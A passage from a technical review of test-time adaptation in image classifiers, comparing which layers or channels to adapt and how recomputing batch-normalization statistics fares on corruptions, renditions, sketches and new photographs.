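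In a 20-layer ResNet on severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, adapting a single layer raised accuracy by 0.4 to 17 points, depending on the layer. Rehan and colleagues ranked the layers on some corruptions and tested the ranking on others. Adapting the top 3 of 21 layers recovered 93% of the gain from adapting all of them. Adapting the top 8 raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 18.4 for all 21, because adapting the remaining layers slightly reduced accuracy. Five of the six most useful layers were the same for both sets of corruptions, so the best layers to adapt did not depend much on the type of corruption.

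The top three layers included one from each of the network's three stages, so they were not all early. Layers in this type of network have 16 channels in the first stage, 32 in the second and 64 in the third, and only one layer from each stage gives the three layers' total of 112 channels. If the hypothesis required nearly all of the useful recomputation to take place in early layers, this result would count against it.

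We can't use the single-layer gains to work out each depth's share of the total benefit, because those gains overlap heavily. Adapting one layer gained up to 17 points, and adapting all the layers gained about 18. Correcting a shift in one layer keeps later layers from inheriting it, so adapting those layers has less left to correct.

### Recomputing only the last layer

In tests on CIFAR-10-C, Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics of only the last normalization layer in a 20-layer ResNet and kept the stored statistics everywhere else. The network did noticeably worse than with no adaptation. They then built a version with a single normalization layer, placed just before the final linear layer. Recomputing that layer's statistics kept most of the usual improvement in calibration, which is how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

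The results are compatible because the modified network learned its weights without internal normalization, so its earlier layers store no means and variances that could be wrong for the new images. In the ordinary network, the earlier layers keep applying outdated statistics, and each ReLU can turn the resulting errors into changes that a new mean and variance won't undo. Nado and colleagues conclude that the final layer can't compensate for the mismatch built up in all the earlier ones.

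The position of the layer probably matters too. In a standard ResNet-20, the last normalization layer is on a branch whose output is added to the block's input. Recomputing the layer's statistics rescales the branch but does not remove the shift in the block's input. In the modified network, the whole signal passes through the normalization layer before it reaches the classifier.

Neither difference fully explains why recomputing only the last layer's statistics did harm rather than just failing to help. It may have made the network too confident. If a corruption has reduced a channel's useful signal, its activations may vary less and the predictions may be suitably uncertain. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores the usual spread but not the missing information, so the network becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The results from Rehan and colleagues are consistent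 with this, since even their least useful layer raised accuracy slightly.

These experiments don't support a simple rule that damage to low-level features must be corrected in early layers. A network designed with one late normalization layer can correct much of a corruption's effect at that layer. In an ordinary network, a late correction may fail simply because the earlier layers still have the wrong statistics, regardless of where the corruption causes the largest shift.

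### Retraining one block with labels

In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues changed weights instead of statistics. They trained a network on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned either the whole network or one block at a time on a small labelled target set. They used held-out labelled target images to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop. They used 1,000 labelled target images for CIFAR-10-C and 5,000, or five per class, for ImageNet-C.

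The paper's main text cites Kar and colleagues for ImageNet-C, but their work is a different collection of image corruptions. The appendix names the standard set by Hendrycks and Dietterich and lists the usual 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

| Target data | Change from the source | Without tuning | All layers | Best single block | Location of best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
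| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | New animal types within each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes within each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | Class labels in reverse order | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | Bird type no longer tied to background | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | Hair colour no longer tied to gender | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

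Experiments that adapt only selected layers give the clearest evidence that the best layers to adapt depend on the kind of shift. In Entity-30, for example, the class "vegetables" contains different vegetables in the target data than in the source data. The images look like ordinary photographs at the pixel level, and adapting the middle of the network worked best.

However, the differences are small in some rows. On ImageNet-C, the best block beat full fine-tuning by only 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of the first block shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Part of the benefit of tuning one block therefore comes from changing fewer weights, which reduces the risk of overfitting a small target set. But changing fewer weights can't explain why the best block moved from one end of the network to the other.

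Lee and colleagues also tested transformers on two natural shifts, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Camelyon17 contains medical images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite pictures of buildings and land use, with African locations as the target. The transformers, which split an image into patches and process them in a series of attention blocks, had been pretrained on images and text using CLIP. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on only 100 labelled images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW, and reported results with two optimizers (procedures for updating weights), SGD and AdamW.

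| Tuned part | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, larger model, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
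| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

With SGD, tuning the embedding layer, which turns patches into the network's first features, worked best for Camelyon17. Tuning the last three blocks worked best for FMoW. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that hospitals differ mainly in lighting, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings. This explanation is plausible, but they measured neither kind of change.

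The AdamW results make the pattern less certain. On Camelyon17, the source model was already 96.2% accurate, and tuning the embedding layer added only 0.7 points. On FMoW, tuning the last three blocks was still best for the smaller transformer, but tuning the whole model worked slightly better than tuning any single part for the larger one. The best depth therefore depends on the model and the training procedure as well as the shift.

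None of these datasets tests the shift to renditions or sketches. The results for Living-17 and Entity-30 support the part of claim 3 about changes of content, but they don't show whether a cartoon of a dog needs the same repair as a new breed of dog.

### The two-layer argument

Lee and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for adapting the first layer. One is that the first layer can undo a change to the input directly. Consider a network $v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $B$ holds the first-layer weights, $\phi$ is ReLU and $v$ holds the output weights. If a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ gives

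$$v^\top\phi(BA^{-1}Ax)=v^\top\phi(Bx),$$

which is the original prediction. Changing only $v$ may not be enough. If $A$ reverses the sign of every input and all the original hidden values were positive, ReLU now outputs only zeros. Conversely, if the inputs stay the same and the correct outputs are all multiplied by $t$, multiplying $v$ by $t$ solves the problem, while changing $B$ may not.

This argument applies to some corruptions better than others. Blur roughly multiplies every image by a fixed matrix $A$, although it can weaken detail too much to recover. Random noise adds different values to every image, so no single $A$ describes it. Recomputing statistics is also much less flexible than changing weights, because it only rescales and shifts each filter's output, while replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ usually means combining the pixels in a new way.

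The other reason is a theorem showing that first-layer tuning can beat full fine-tuning when labelled data is scarce. The proof uses a linear network with one hidden unit, so the prediction is $v\,b^\top x$, where $v$ is a single number and $b$ is a list of input weights. It assumes the following:

- The source inputs fill a space of $d_{\text{src}}$ dimensions, and the trained network makes no errors on them.
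- Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution. The other half lie in $d_{\text{orth}}$ new dimensions at right angles to the source ones. The same linear rule gives the correct output for both halves.
- The number $n$ of labelled target examples is greater than $10\,d_{\text{orth}}\ln(2/\delta)$ but less than $d_{\text{src}}$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, tuning $b$ alone then reaches zero target error, while tuning both $b$ and $v$ always leaves some error.

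This happens because the examples cover the new dimensions but miss part of the source space. Gradient descent changes $b$ only along the directions of its training examples, so $b$'s response to a missing source direction stays the same. The prediction for that direction was correct before tuning, so any change in $v$ makes it wrong. For example, raising $v$ from 1 to 1.1 makes the prediction 10% too large.

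Full fine-tuning can't reach zero error by returning $v$ to its starting value either. When both layers learn in very small steps, $v^2-\lVert b\rVert^2$ stays constant, so if $v$ ends where it started, $b$ must end with its original length. Then $b$ could fit the new dimensions only if its random starting weights had exactly the right length there, which has probability zero.

The theorem is an existence result for an idealized network. It doesn't give the size of the remaining error, and because the network has only two layers, it can't compare early, middle and late blocks. Its target data also isn't much like a corrupted image set, since half of it is unchanged and the other half lies in new dimensions. The theorem explains how tuning too many weights can erase useful knowledge, but it doesn't show that adaptation to real corruptions should happen in the first layer.

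### Updating one block without labels

Test-time adaptation uses no labels, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMO. MEMO makes several altered copies of a test image, averages the network's predictions for them, and adjusts the weights to make the average more confident. The network returns to its original weights after every image in the "reset" version and keeps the changes in the "online" version.

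| Updated part | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |

In the online setting, updating only the early layers worked best, by a wide margin on ImageNet-C. But when the network was reset after each image, updating every layer worked best on both datasets. The advantage of the early layers therefore seems to come mainly from stability. Small errors in the updates accumulate over a stream of images, and freezing most of the network limits their effect.

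The 1.8% figure may also exaggerate the problem. Lee and colleagues used the published settings for ImageNet-C without tuning them, and tested on only 2,000 images to limit computation. The network was a transformer, so this result doesn't concern recomputed batch statistics. They did not test the middle or late blocks separately in either online experiment, so the results show that early updates beat updating only the output layer, but not that they beat updating another block of the same size.

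Updating only the transformer's first layer online lowered accuracy on the fog corruption from 55.2% to 46.5% and on the contrast corruption from 53.3% to 48.9%. Updating the transformer's whole first block raised accuracy slightly on both. Fog and contrast are simple changes in appearance, so the very first layer is not always the best place to correct a low-level shift.

Lee and colleagues also tried freezing layers with Tent, which trains only the scales and offsets of normalization layers. They report that this "did not produce expected results" and did not pursue it. Tent is closer to recomputing statistics than MEMO is, so their findings about weights may not hold for normalization.

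### Leaving out class-sensitive channels

Vianna and colleagues developed a method that chooses which channels to adapt, rather than which layers. Before deployment, it records how far each channel's mean and variance move when the source data contains only one class. At test time, it leaves the most class-sensitive channels unadapted. The share of unadapted channels rises steadily from 0% in the first normalization layer to 100% in the last.

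The method runs twice. On the first pass it assumes all classes are equally common, and on the second it uses the class proportions from its first predictions. It therefore responds to changes in class proportions, but the share of channels it adapts at each depth is the same for every dataset.

On the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions with all ten classes present, recomputing every channel raised accuracy by 25.2 points. The selective method, which leaves most late channels alone, raised it by 23.1 points, about 8% less. With one class present, recomputing every channel lowered accuracy by 42.2 points, while the selective method raised it by 3.8.

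Depth accounts for much, but not all, of this protection. When Vianna and colleagues chose channels at random but kept the same share at each depth, the loss with one class was 14.1 points. Choosing channels by class sensitivity and assuming equal class proportions reduced the loss to 1.3 points. Early layers are generally safer, but some of their channels carry class information that recomputation can damage.

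Late channels mattered more on ImageNet-C. With images from 500 classes, full recomputation gained 10.7 points at the highest severity, and the selective method gained 7.1. This fits the large late-layer distances that Schneider and colleagues found on the same benchmark. A strictly early-layer explanation of corruptions fits CIFAR-10-C better than ImageNet-C, although the networks also differed, with 26 layers for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet.

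Vianna and colleagues also tested a real rather than synthetic shift, using liver scans from another institution. In the original mix of patients, recomputing every channel raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while the selective method raised it by 0.9. When they balanced healthy and fatty livers, the gains were 6.4 and 8.2 points, respectively. Because class proportions affected which method did better for the same change of institution, the scans don't show whether that change affected early or late layers. The results also varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs.

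### Methods that choose layers

A method that selects layers automatically could provide evidence about depth if it consistently chose early layers for corruptions and later ones for other shifts. The available methods use quite different criteria, and most provide little such evidence.

Lee and colleagues gave larger updates to layers whose gradients were large relative to their weights. A gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the weights. In the experiments with artificially damaged blocks, this rule correctly gave the largest updates to the damaged block. With real shifts, it matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the main comparison. However, it usually did worse than tuning only the best single block, and never beat it by more than 0.3 points. They did not analyse which layers received the largest updates under real shifts.

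*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses almost the opposite rule. For each batch, it chooses the layer with the smallest gradient, on the grounds that this layer already fits the data best and needs the least adjustment. The candidate layers all follow a shared encoder, which the method can also update, so its choices provide little evidence about early and late features. A method in *Exploring Test Time Adaptation for Subcortical Segmentation of the Fetal Brain* (2025) selects the layers whose activations differ most between source and target. It weights the activations by their influence on the adaptation loss, so a large shift counts for less if it has little effect on that loss.

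*A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) compared several datasets, networks and losses, and found that the best layers to adapt depended on the loss as well as the shift. If the best layers for the same images change with the loss, the location of the shift alone can't determine them.

*ZOTTA* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking measured shifts with successful repairs. The method sorts each layer's features from 64 source images and 64 shifted images into two clusters, without using the images' origins. A layer's purity is 1 if the clusters match the origins perfectly and 0.5 if they mix source and shifted images evenly. The method updates only layers with a purity of at least 0.6.

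In ViT-Base, a transformer, purity was high in the early layers and fell to about 0.5 in the deep ones. Updating layers 3 to 5 worked better on ImageNet-C than updating all layers, while updating layers 6 to 8 worked worse. Updating the first layer also reduced accuracy, perhaps because later layers depend on its basic features. For a ResNet-50, the method chose the second of the network's four stages.

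Both networks use forms of normalization that don't pool statistics over a batch, so the method trains the normalization layers' scales and offsets instead. It estimates the effect of each update by making small random changes to these parameters, and the estimate gets noisier as more parameters are trained. Updating three layers could therefore work better than updating all of them for a reason unrelated to the shift. The failure of updates to layers 6 to 8 is better evidence that depth matters, because that test also updated three layers.

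The same paper reports a consistent result for EATA, a method that trains normalization scales and offsets by ordinary gradient descent. EATA raised the transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 66.5%, but only to 59.4% when it could update just the last two blocks. Updating those blocks alone therefore provided about a third of the gain.

### Early repair beyond corruptions

Together, the interventions are reasonable evidence that adapting early or early-to-middle layers suits corruptions. The evidence is strongest for labelled fine-tuning and for small images. It is weaker for recomputed statistics, because the best three layers in the experiment by Rehan and colleagues came from all three stages, and late channels contributed noticeably on ImageNet-C.

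The contrast with other shifts has much less support. Most of the label-free experiments used only corruptions, so they can't show whether early repair fails on renditions or sketches. Zhang and colleagues are a partial exception because they also tested their method on renditions and sketches. The table compares their method with EATA, which can update normalization layers throughout the network.

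| Network and method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adaptation | 31.3% | 40.2% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-50, second stage only | 44.9% | 43.0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50, EATA | 47.1% | 47.7% | 37.5% |
| ViT-Base, no adaptation | 55.5% | 59.5% | 44.9% |
| ViT-Base, layers 3 to 5 only | 66.6% | 61.5% | 47.3% |
| ViT-Base, EATA | 66.5% | 63.3% | 50.9% |

On corruptions, updating a few fairly early layers gained 86% as much as EATA in the ResNet and about the same in the transformer. It gained only 37% and 53% as much on renditions, and 26% and 40% as much on sketches. This pattern would follow from claim 3 if renditions and sketches required changes deeper in the network. The missing classes in ImageNet-R can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was wider on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes.

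But the methods differ in their losses as well as in the layers they update, and only EATA calculates its gradients directly. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues chose their layers using speckle noise and kept the same layers for every test set. If they had used sketches instead, the purity rule might have selected later layers or the same ones. If it had selected the same ones, something other than the depth of the updated layers would have to explain the smaller gains.

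## Comparisons across corruptions, renditions and new photographs

Claim 3 can also be tested without measuring or selecting layers, by applying the same method to many kinds of test data. The method used here recomputes the statistics in every batch normalization layer of a convolutional network. If corruptions are low-level shifts and renditions are high-level ones, this should raise accuracy a lot on corrupted photographs and hardly at all on drawings, sketches or photographs with new content.

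### Gains by dataset

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-D109, which Marsden and colleagues built from DomainNet, contains clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches from 109 ImageNet classes.

| Study | Test set | Before | After | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 50.7% | 11.5 | 29% |
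| Schneider and colleagues | ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 40.1% | 3.9 | 11% |
| Schneider and colleagues | ObjectNet | 21.8% | 24.0% | 2.2 | 10% |
| Burns and Steinhardt | ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 8.8 | 23% |
| Burns and Steinhardt | Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 3.1 | 43% |
| Burns and Steinhardt | ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | −2.3 | −4% |
| Marsden and colleagues | ImageNet-C, highest severity | 18.0% | 31.4% | 13.4 | 74% |
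| Marsden and colleagues | ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 39.5% | 3.3 | 9% |
| Marsden and colleagues | ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 26.4% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Marsden and colleagues | ImageNet-D109 | 41.2% | 44.9% | 3.7 | 9% |

Schneider and colleagues found no gain on ImageNet-V2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%.

Gains from different studies are not strictly comparable, partly because the studies estimated the statistics from different numbers of images. Schneider and colleagues used all 50,000 images of each ImageNet-C condition, while Marsden and colleagues used only the current test batch. With 32 images per condition, Benz and colleagues reached 48.7% on ImageNet-C. Small batches are a bigger problem where adaptation offers less to gain. On ImageNet-R, adaptation needed more than 32 images to beat the unadapted network, compared with about eight on ImageNet-C.

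Within each study, though, corruptions gained the most points. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) found the same contrast, with recomputation raising accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7% on severe ImageNet-C corruptions but only from 56.7% to 59.0% on a 126-class version of DomainNet. On Office-Home, which contains art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of everyday objects, recomputation lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 59.3%. The paper suggests that such shifts barely change the means and variances, but it reports no measurements of this. The PACS experiment described earlier is evidence against that suggestion, since paintings, cartoons and sketches formed separate clusters by their channel statistics.

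The small gains on renditions and sketches also depend on the network. All 22 convolutional networks that Marsden and colleagues tested gained 6.9 to 13.4 points on ImageNet-C. Eighteen gained on ImageNet-R, but only 11 gained on ImageNet-Sketch, where one small network designed for phones lost 5.6 points.

Differences between individual corruptions are even larger than the average suggests. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C at the middle severity. Adaptation raised accuracy by 28.9 points on Gaussian noise but lowered it by 7.3 on JPEG compression and 7.8 on brightness. There was room to improve on JPEG compression, because a ResNet-20 trained on compressed pictures reached 86.4%, compared with 76.1% for the unadapted network. Noisy estimates from only 32 images may explain some of these losses.

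### Points and relative gains

A relative gain is the gain in points divided by the accuracy before adaptation, so it can be large just because the network started near zero. On Stylized ImageNet, a gain of 3.1 points is a relative gain of 43% because the starting accuracy was 7.1%. In an extreme case, Nado and colleagues found that the accuracy of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, rose from 1.80% to 1.87% on ImageNet-A. That is a relative gain of about 4%, but it amounts to about five more correct classifications among 7,500 images.

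Measured in points, corruptions gain much more than the other shifts, as claim 3 predicts. But Stylized ImageNet, which mostly changes texture, gains about as little as the renditions and sketches, so a small gain can't by itself identify a high-level shift. In relative terms, Stylized ImageNet gains more than the ImageNet-C average, which is consistent with the view of recomputation as style transfer. Renditions, sketches and ObjectNet all gain about 10%, so the relative measure doesn't separate a change of artistic style from a change of viewpoint.

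A third measure is the share of the lost accuracy that adaptation recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is 76.1% for this network. The formula applies only when both sets have the same classes, so it can't be used for ImageNet-R, ObjectNet or ImageNet-D109. For ImageNet-C, the share is 23% in Burns and Steinhardt's results and also in those of Marsden and colleagues, although their starting accuracies were 20 points apart. The share is 4.5% for Stylized ImageNet and 4.4% for ImageNet-Sketch.

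By this measure, recomputation repairs about as little of the damage from random painting styles as from sketches. If Burns and Steinhardt are right that Stylized ImageNet changes almost only texture and style, the distinction between low-level and high-level shifts can't explain why recomputation helps so much less on Stylized ImageNet than on ImageNet-C. One difference is that each Stylized ImageNet picture has its own style, while experimenters usually adapt to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time.

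### Shuffling the corruptions

Schneider and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by shuffling ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together. The unadapted ResNet-50 had an error of 61.1% on the mixed images, almost the same as its 60.8% average on the separate conditions. Recomputing the statistics lowered the error only to 60.9%, a gain of 0.2 points, compared with 11.5 points when the conditions were separate.

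The experiment separates low-level corruption from systematic shift, which usually occur together in ImageNet-C. Each image was still corrupted, but the images no longer shifted in similar ways. Low-level change is therefore not enough for recomputation to work. The shift must also be systematic, as the theory of affine shifts predicts.

Marsden and colleagues repeated the comparison on several datasets. They kept the corruptions at the highest severity and shuffled only the types. They used ResNet-50 for the two ImageNet-based sets and other convolutional networks for the CIFAR sets.

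| Test set | Gain with each type separate | Gain with types shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 13.4 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-D109 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The ImageNet-C result agrees with that of Schneider and colleagues, and with the mixed-corruption results from the tests of CAFe described earlier.

Mixing corruptions over time causes a similar problem. In a test in *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023), each batch of 16 images had only one corruption, but the network took its statistics from the previous ten batches. Recomputing the statistics worked only when the corruption stayed the same for many images in a row. A method in *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) that adapts to each image individually did about as well on shuffled corruptions as on ordered ones. The method does more than recompute statistics, but the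 result fits the idea that pooling different shifts causes the failure.

### Mixtures that still benefit

Nado and colleagues mixed 5 or 19 corruptions in batches of 500 and found that recomputation still helped on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, though less than with a single corruption. Several differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict the shuffled control.

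The results depend on the dataset. Marsden and colleagues also found a sizable gain on shuffled CIFAR-10-C, so only the ImageNet-C results conflict. A mixture of 5 corruptions is also less varied than one of 15 or 19.

The studies also emphasized different outcomes. Nado and colleagues' main chart for mixtures shows calibration, and their accuracy charts are in an appendix. Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. On ImageNet-V2, for example, recomputation reduced their measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.085 to 0.065 but lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. Better calibration is therefore compatible with the nearly unchanged error that Schneider and colleagues found.

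Batch size could contribute too, but larger batches don't remove the problem of pooling different shifts.

It is less clear why CIFAR-10-C keeps so much of its gain. One possible reason comes from Benz and colleagues, who recomputed the means and variances separately. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 68.2% without adaptation, 69.3% with new means only and 79.3% with new variances only. On ImageNet-C, either change alone made ResNet-50 worse, but both together helped. Shuffling can cancel opposite shifts in the mean while leaving the pooled variance too high, so a network that benefits mainly from new variances might still improve. But new variances alone also helped on CIFAR-100-C, where the shuffled gain nearly disappeared, so this can't be the full explanation.

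### Why renditions fall in between

Mixing reduces the gain on shuffled corruptions, but a rough test on ImageNet-D109 suggests that it isn't the main reason for the small gain on ImageNet-R, which mixes many styles of rendition. Even when the network processed each of ImageNet-D109's five kinds of pictures separately, the gain was only 3.7 points. Shuffling them reduced the gain by only 1.1 points.

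The test is imperfect because a single category, such as paintings, contains many styles. One of the five categories is photographs, which may gain little and lower the average gain. The unadapted network also did much better on ImageNet-D109 than on severe corruptions, so it had less accuracy to recover.

ImageNet-Sketch provides further evidence for claim 3. It has the same classes as the validation set and one broad style, so neither missing classes nor a mixture of very different media can easily explain its small gain. Changes in shape are a more likely cause, but there is also a possible low-level one. Many sketches are surrounded by blank paper, which could shift the statistics of background positions more than those of the object, and the black-border experiment showed that recomputation can do harm in that situation. This could be tested by cropping each sketch closely around the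 object and measuring the gain again.

The difference between corruptions and renditions also depends on how the network was trained. Schneider and colleagues adapted several ResNet-50s trained with methods meant to make them more robust:

| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| With Stylized ImageNet | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| AugMix (mixes several altered copies of each image) | 11.4 | 3.2 |
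| DeepAugment (distorts images with altered neural networks) | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.4 | 4.3 |

The standard network gained about three times as much on corruptions as on renditions. For the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, the ratio was only one and a half. Much of the difference between the two gains therefore comes from the standard network's particular weakness to corruptions. Training on the randomly restyled pictures of Stylized ImageNet should have reduced the need to correct texture, but the gain on renditions rose slightly. This makes it harder to attribute the gain on renditions to corrected texture.

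These results fit a mixture of low-level and high-level change better than a strict division between corruptions and renditions. Most networks gain some accuracy on renditions, so part of that shift is systematic enough for new means and variances to correct. But the gain remains small even when the styles are sorted or the classes match, so something else probably causes most of the lost accuracy.

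Repeating an experiment by Benz and colleagues on ImageNet-R could show whether the correctable part of the rendition shift is low-level. On CIFAR-10-C, they recomputed the statistics in only one third of a ResNet-50 at a time. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 83.7% with the first third, 75.6% with the middle third and 74.5% with the last. Recomputing the statistics in every layer gave 83.1%. The first third was also best for most of the other networks, though the middle third was better for one Wide ResNet. If the smaller gain on ImageNet-R also came from early layers, the correctable part of the rendition shift would look much like a corruption.

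### New photographs

ImageNet-V2 seems to be the clearest case where recomputing the statistics doesn't help, possibly because its photographs don't differ from the originals in any consistent way. Schneider and colleagues found that, as the batch grew, the adapted network's accuracy approached the unadapted network's on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. They concluded that ImageNet-V2 has no systematic shift for new statistics to correct.

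Much of the fall in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 may also come from how its creators selected the photographs. They estimated how often crowd workers matched each photograph to its class and tried to reproduce the frequencies in the original set. Schneider and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that noise in these estimates had biased the selection. Correcting the bias reduced the fall from 11.7 points to 3.6. The lack of a gain on ImageNet-V2 is therefore weak evidence of how recomputation handles high-level shifts, because the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 may not be a high-level one.

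In some studies, accuracy fell rather than staying the same. Small batches may be part of the reason in Nado and colleagues' results. Burns and Steinhardt found another cause, the mismatch described earlier between randomly altered training images and unaltered test images. To correct it, they estimated the new statistics on target images altered in the same way as the training images, then made predictions on the unaltered ones.

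| Test set | No adaptation | Recomputed on unaltered images | Recomputed with training augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

This turned the 2.3-point loss on ImageNet-V2 into a 0.6-point gain, so the loss was not evidence that the new photographs differ in a way that adaptation makes worse. However, the mismatch with training can't be the only cause, because it should affect ordinary ImageNet photographs just as much, and the loss there was only 0.5 points. ImageNet-V2 may contain more photographs that the network only just classifies correctly, so the same disturbance changes more predictions. That would explain some of the difference, though perhaps not a loss more than four times as large.

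The difference in gains between datasets also depends on how Burns and Steinhardt estimated the statistics. The gain on ImageNet-C exceeded the gain on ImageNet-V2 by 11.1 points with unaltered images but by only 4.6 points with augmentation, a reduction of more than half.

Augmentation may have hurt on ImageNet-C because ImageNet training usually crops and resizes pictures. Resizing can smooth noise or change the scale of a blur, so the new statistics would no longer describe the corruption accurately. The CIFAR-10 training images were cropped without resizing, and augmentation raised accuracy after adaptation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 83.6% to 86.7%.

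Recomputation can help with new photographs when their surroundings change more consistently. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) describes tests on CORe50, a collection of object images divided into 11 domains. The average gain grew with the batch size and with the number of domains left out of training. The average covered all 11 domains, including those used in training, so some of the growth with left-out domains reflects the larger share of test domains that were new.

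### Missing features or unsystematic shifts

Schneider and colleagues give two explanations for the small gain on ObjectNet, an unsystematic shift and missing features, and both could be true. Computing separate statistics for groups of similar images could help with an unsystematic shift, but the model would need new training to learn missing features.

Their results for networks without batch normalization give some support to the first explanation for ObjectNet. One ResNet-50 used group normalization, which normalizes each image separately. Another used Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that the network doesn't need normalization. The table gives both networks' errors.

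| Network | ObjectNet | Shuffled ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, unadapted | 78.2% | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| Batch normalization, recomputed | 76.0% | 60.9% | 59.9% |
| Group normalization | 70.8% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Fixup | 71.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% |

Both alternatives did better than the adapted network on ObjectNet and shuffled ImageNet-C, but the adapted network did best on ImageNet-R. ObjectNet therefore behaves like a set of unsystematic shifts, while ImageNet-R behaves more like a systematic one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the networks learned different weights and may have learned different features.

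Schneider and colleagues also blame the learned features in the case of ImageNet-A, and there the explanation is more plausible. The way the photographs were selected guarantees a low score for ResNet-50, but DenseNet-121 also got fewer than 2% right, which suggests that ImageNet classifiers share a weakness on these photographs.

The earlier proposal to fit a new output layer to labelled target images, with the features held fixed, would need a baseline. Researchers could fit a second output layer to the same number of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes. If accuracy were much lower on the target images, the features would probably lack information needed to classify them. For ImageNet-A, the features should come from a network that was not used to select the photographs.

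Researchers could also run the reverse of the shuffled control on ObjectNet. They would group its photographs by combination of background, rotation and viewpoint, keep the same mix of classes in every group, and recompute the statistics for each group. A much larger gain would show that the original shift was correctable but unsystematic. If the gain stayed small, missing features would become the more likely explanation, although a new viewpoint can also rearrange features in ways that means and variances don't capture.

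## Evidence from transformers and heavily pretrained models

Corruptions may shift feature statistics in a way that harms any image classifier, or batch normalization may create much of the problem by applying stored source statistics to images they don't fit. Almost all the evidence so far comes from networks with batch normalization, so it is consistent with both explanations. Most transformers store no such statistics, which makes them a useful test.

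### Why layer normalization leaves nothing to recompute

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a token, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in ViT-Base, a common mid-sized model). Each place in the list corresponds to a channel, and each token corresponds to a position in the channel map. Layer normalization works inside a single token. For a token with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ it computes

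$$m=\frac1d\sum_j x_j,\qquad s^2=\frac1d\sum_j(x_j-m)^2,\qquad y_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-m}{s}+\beta_j .$$

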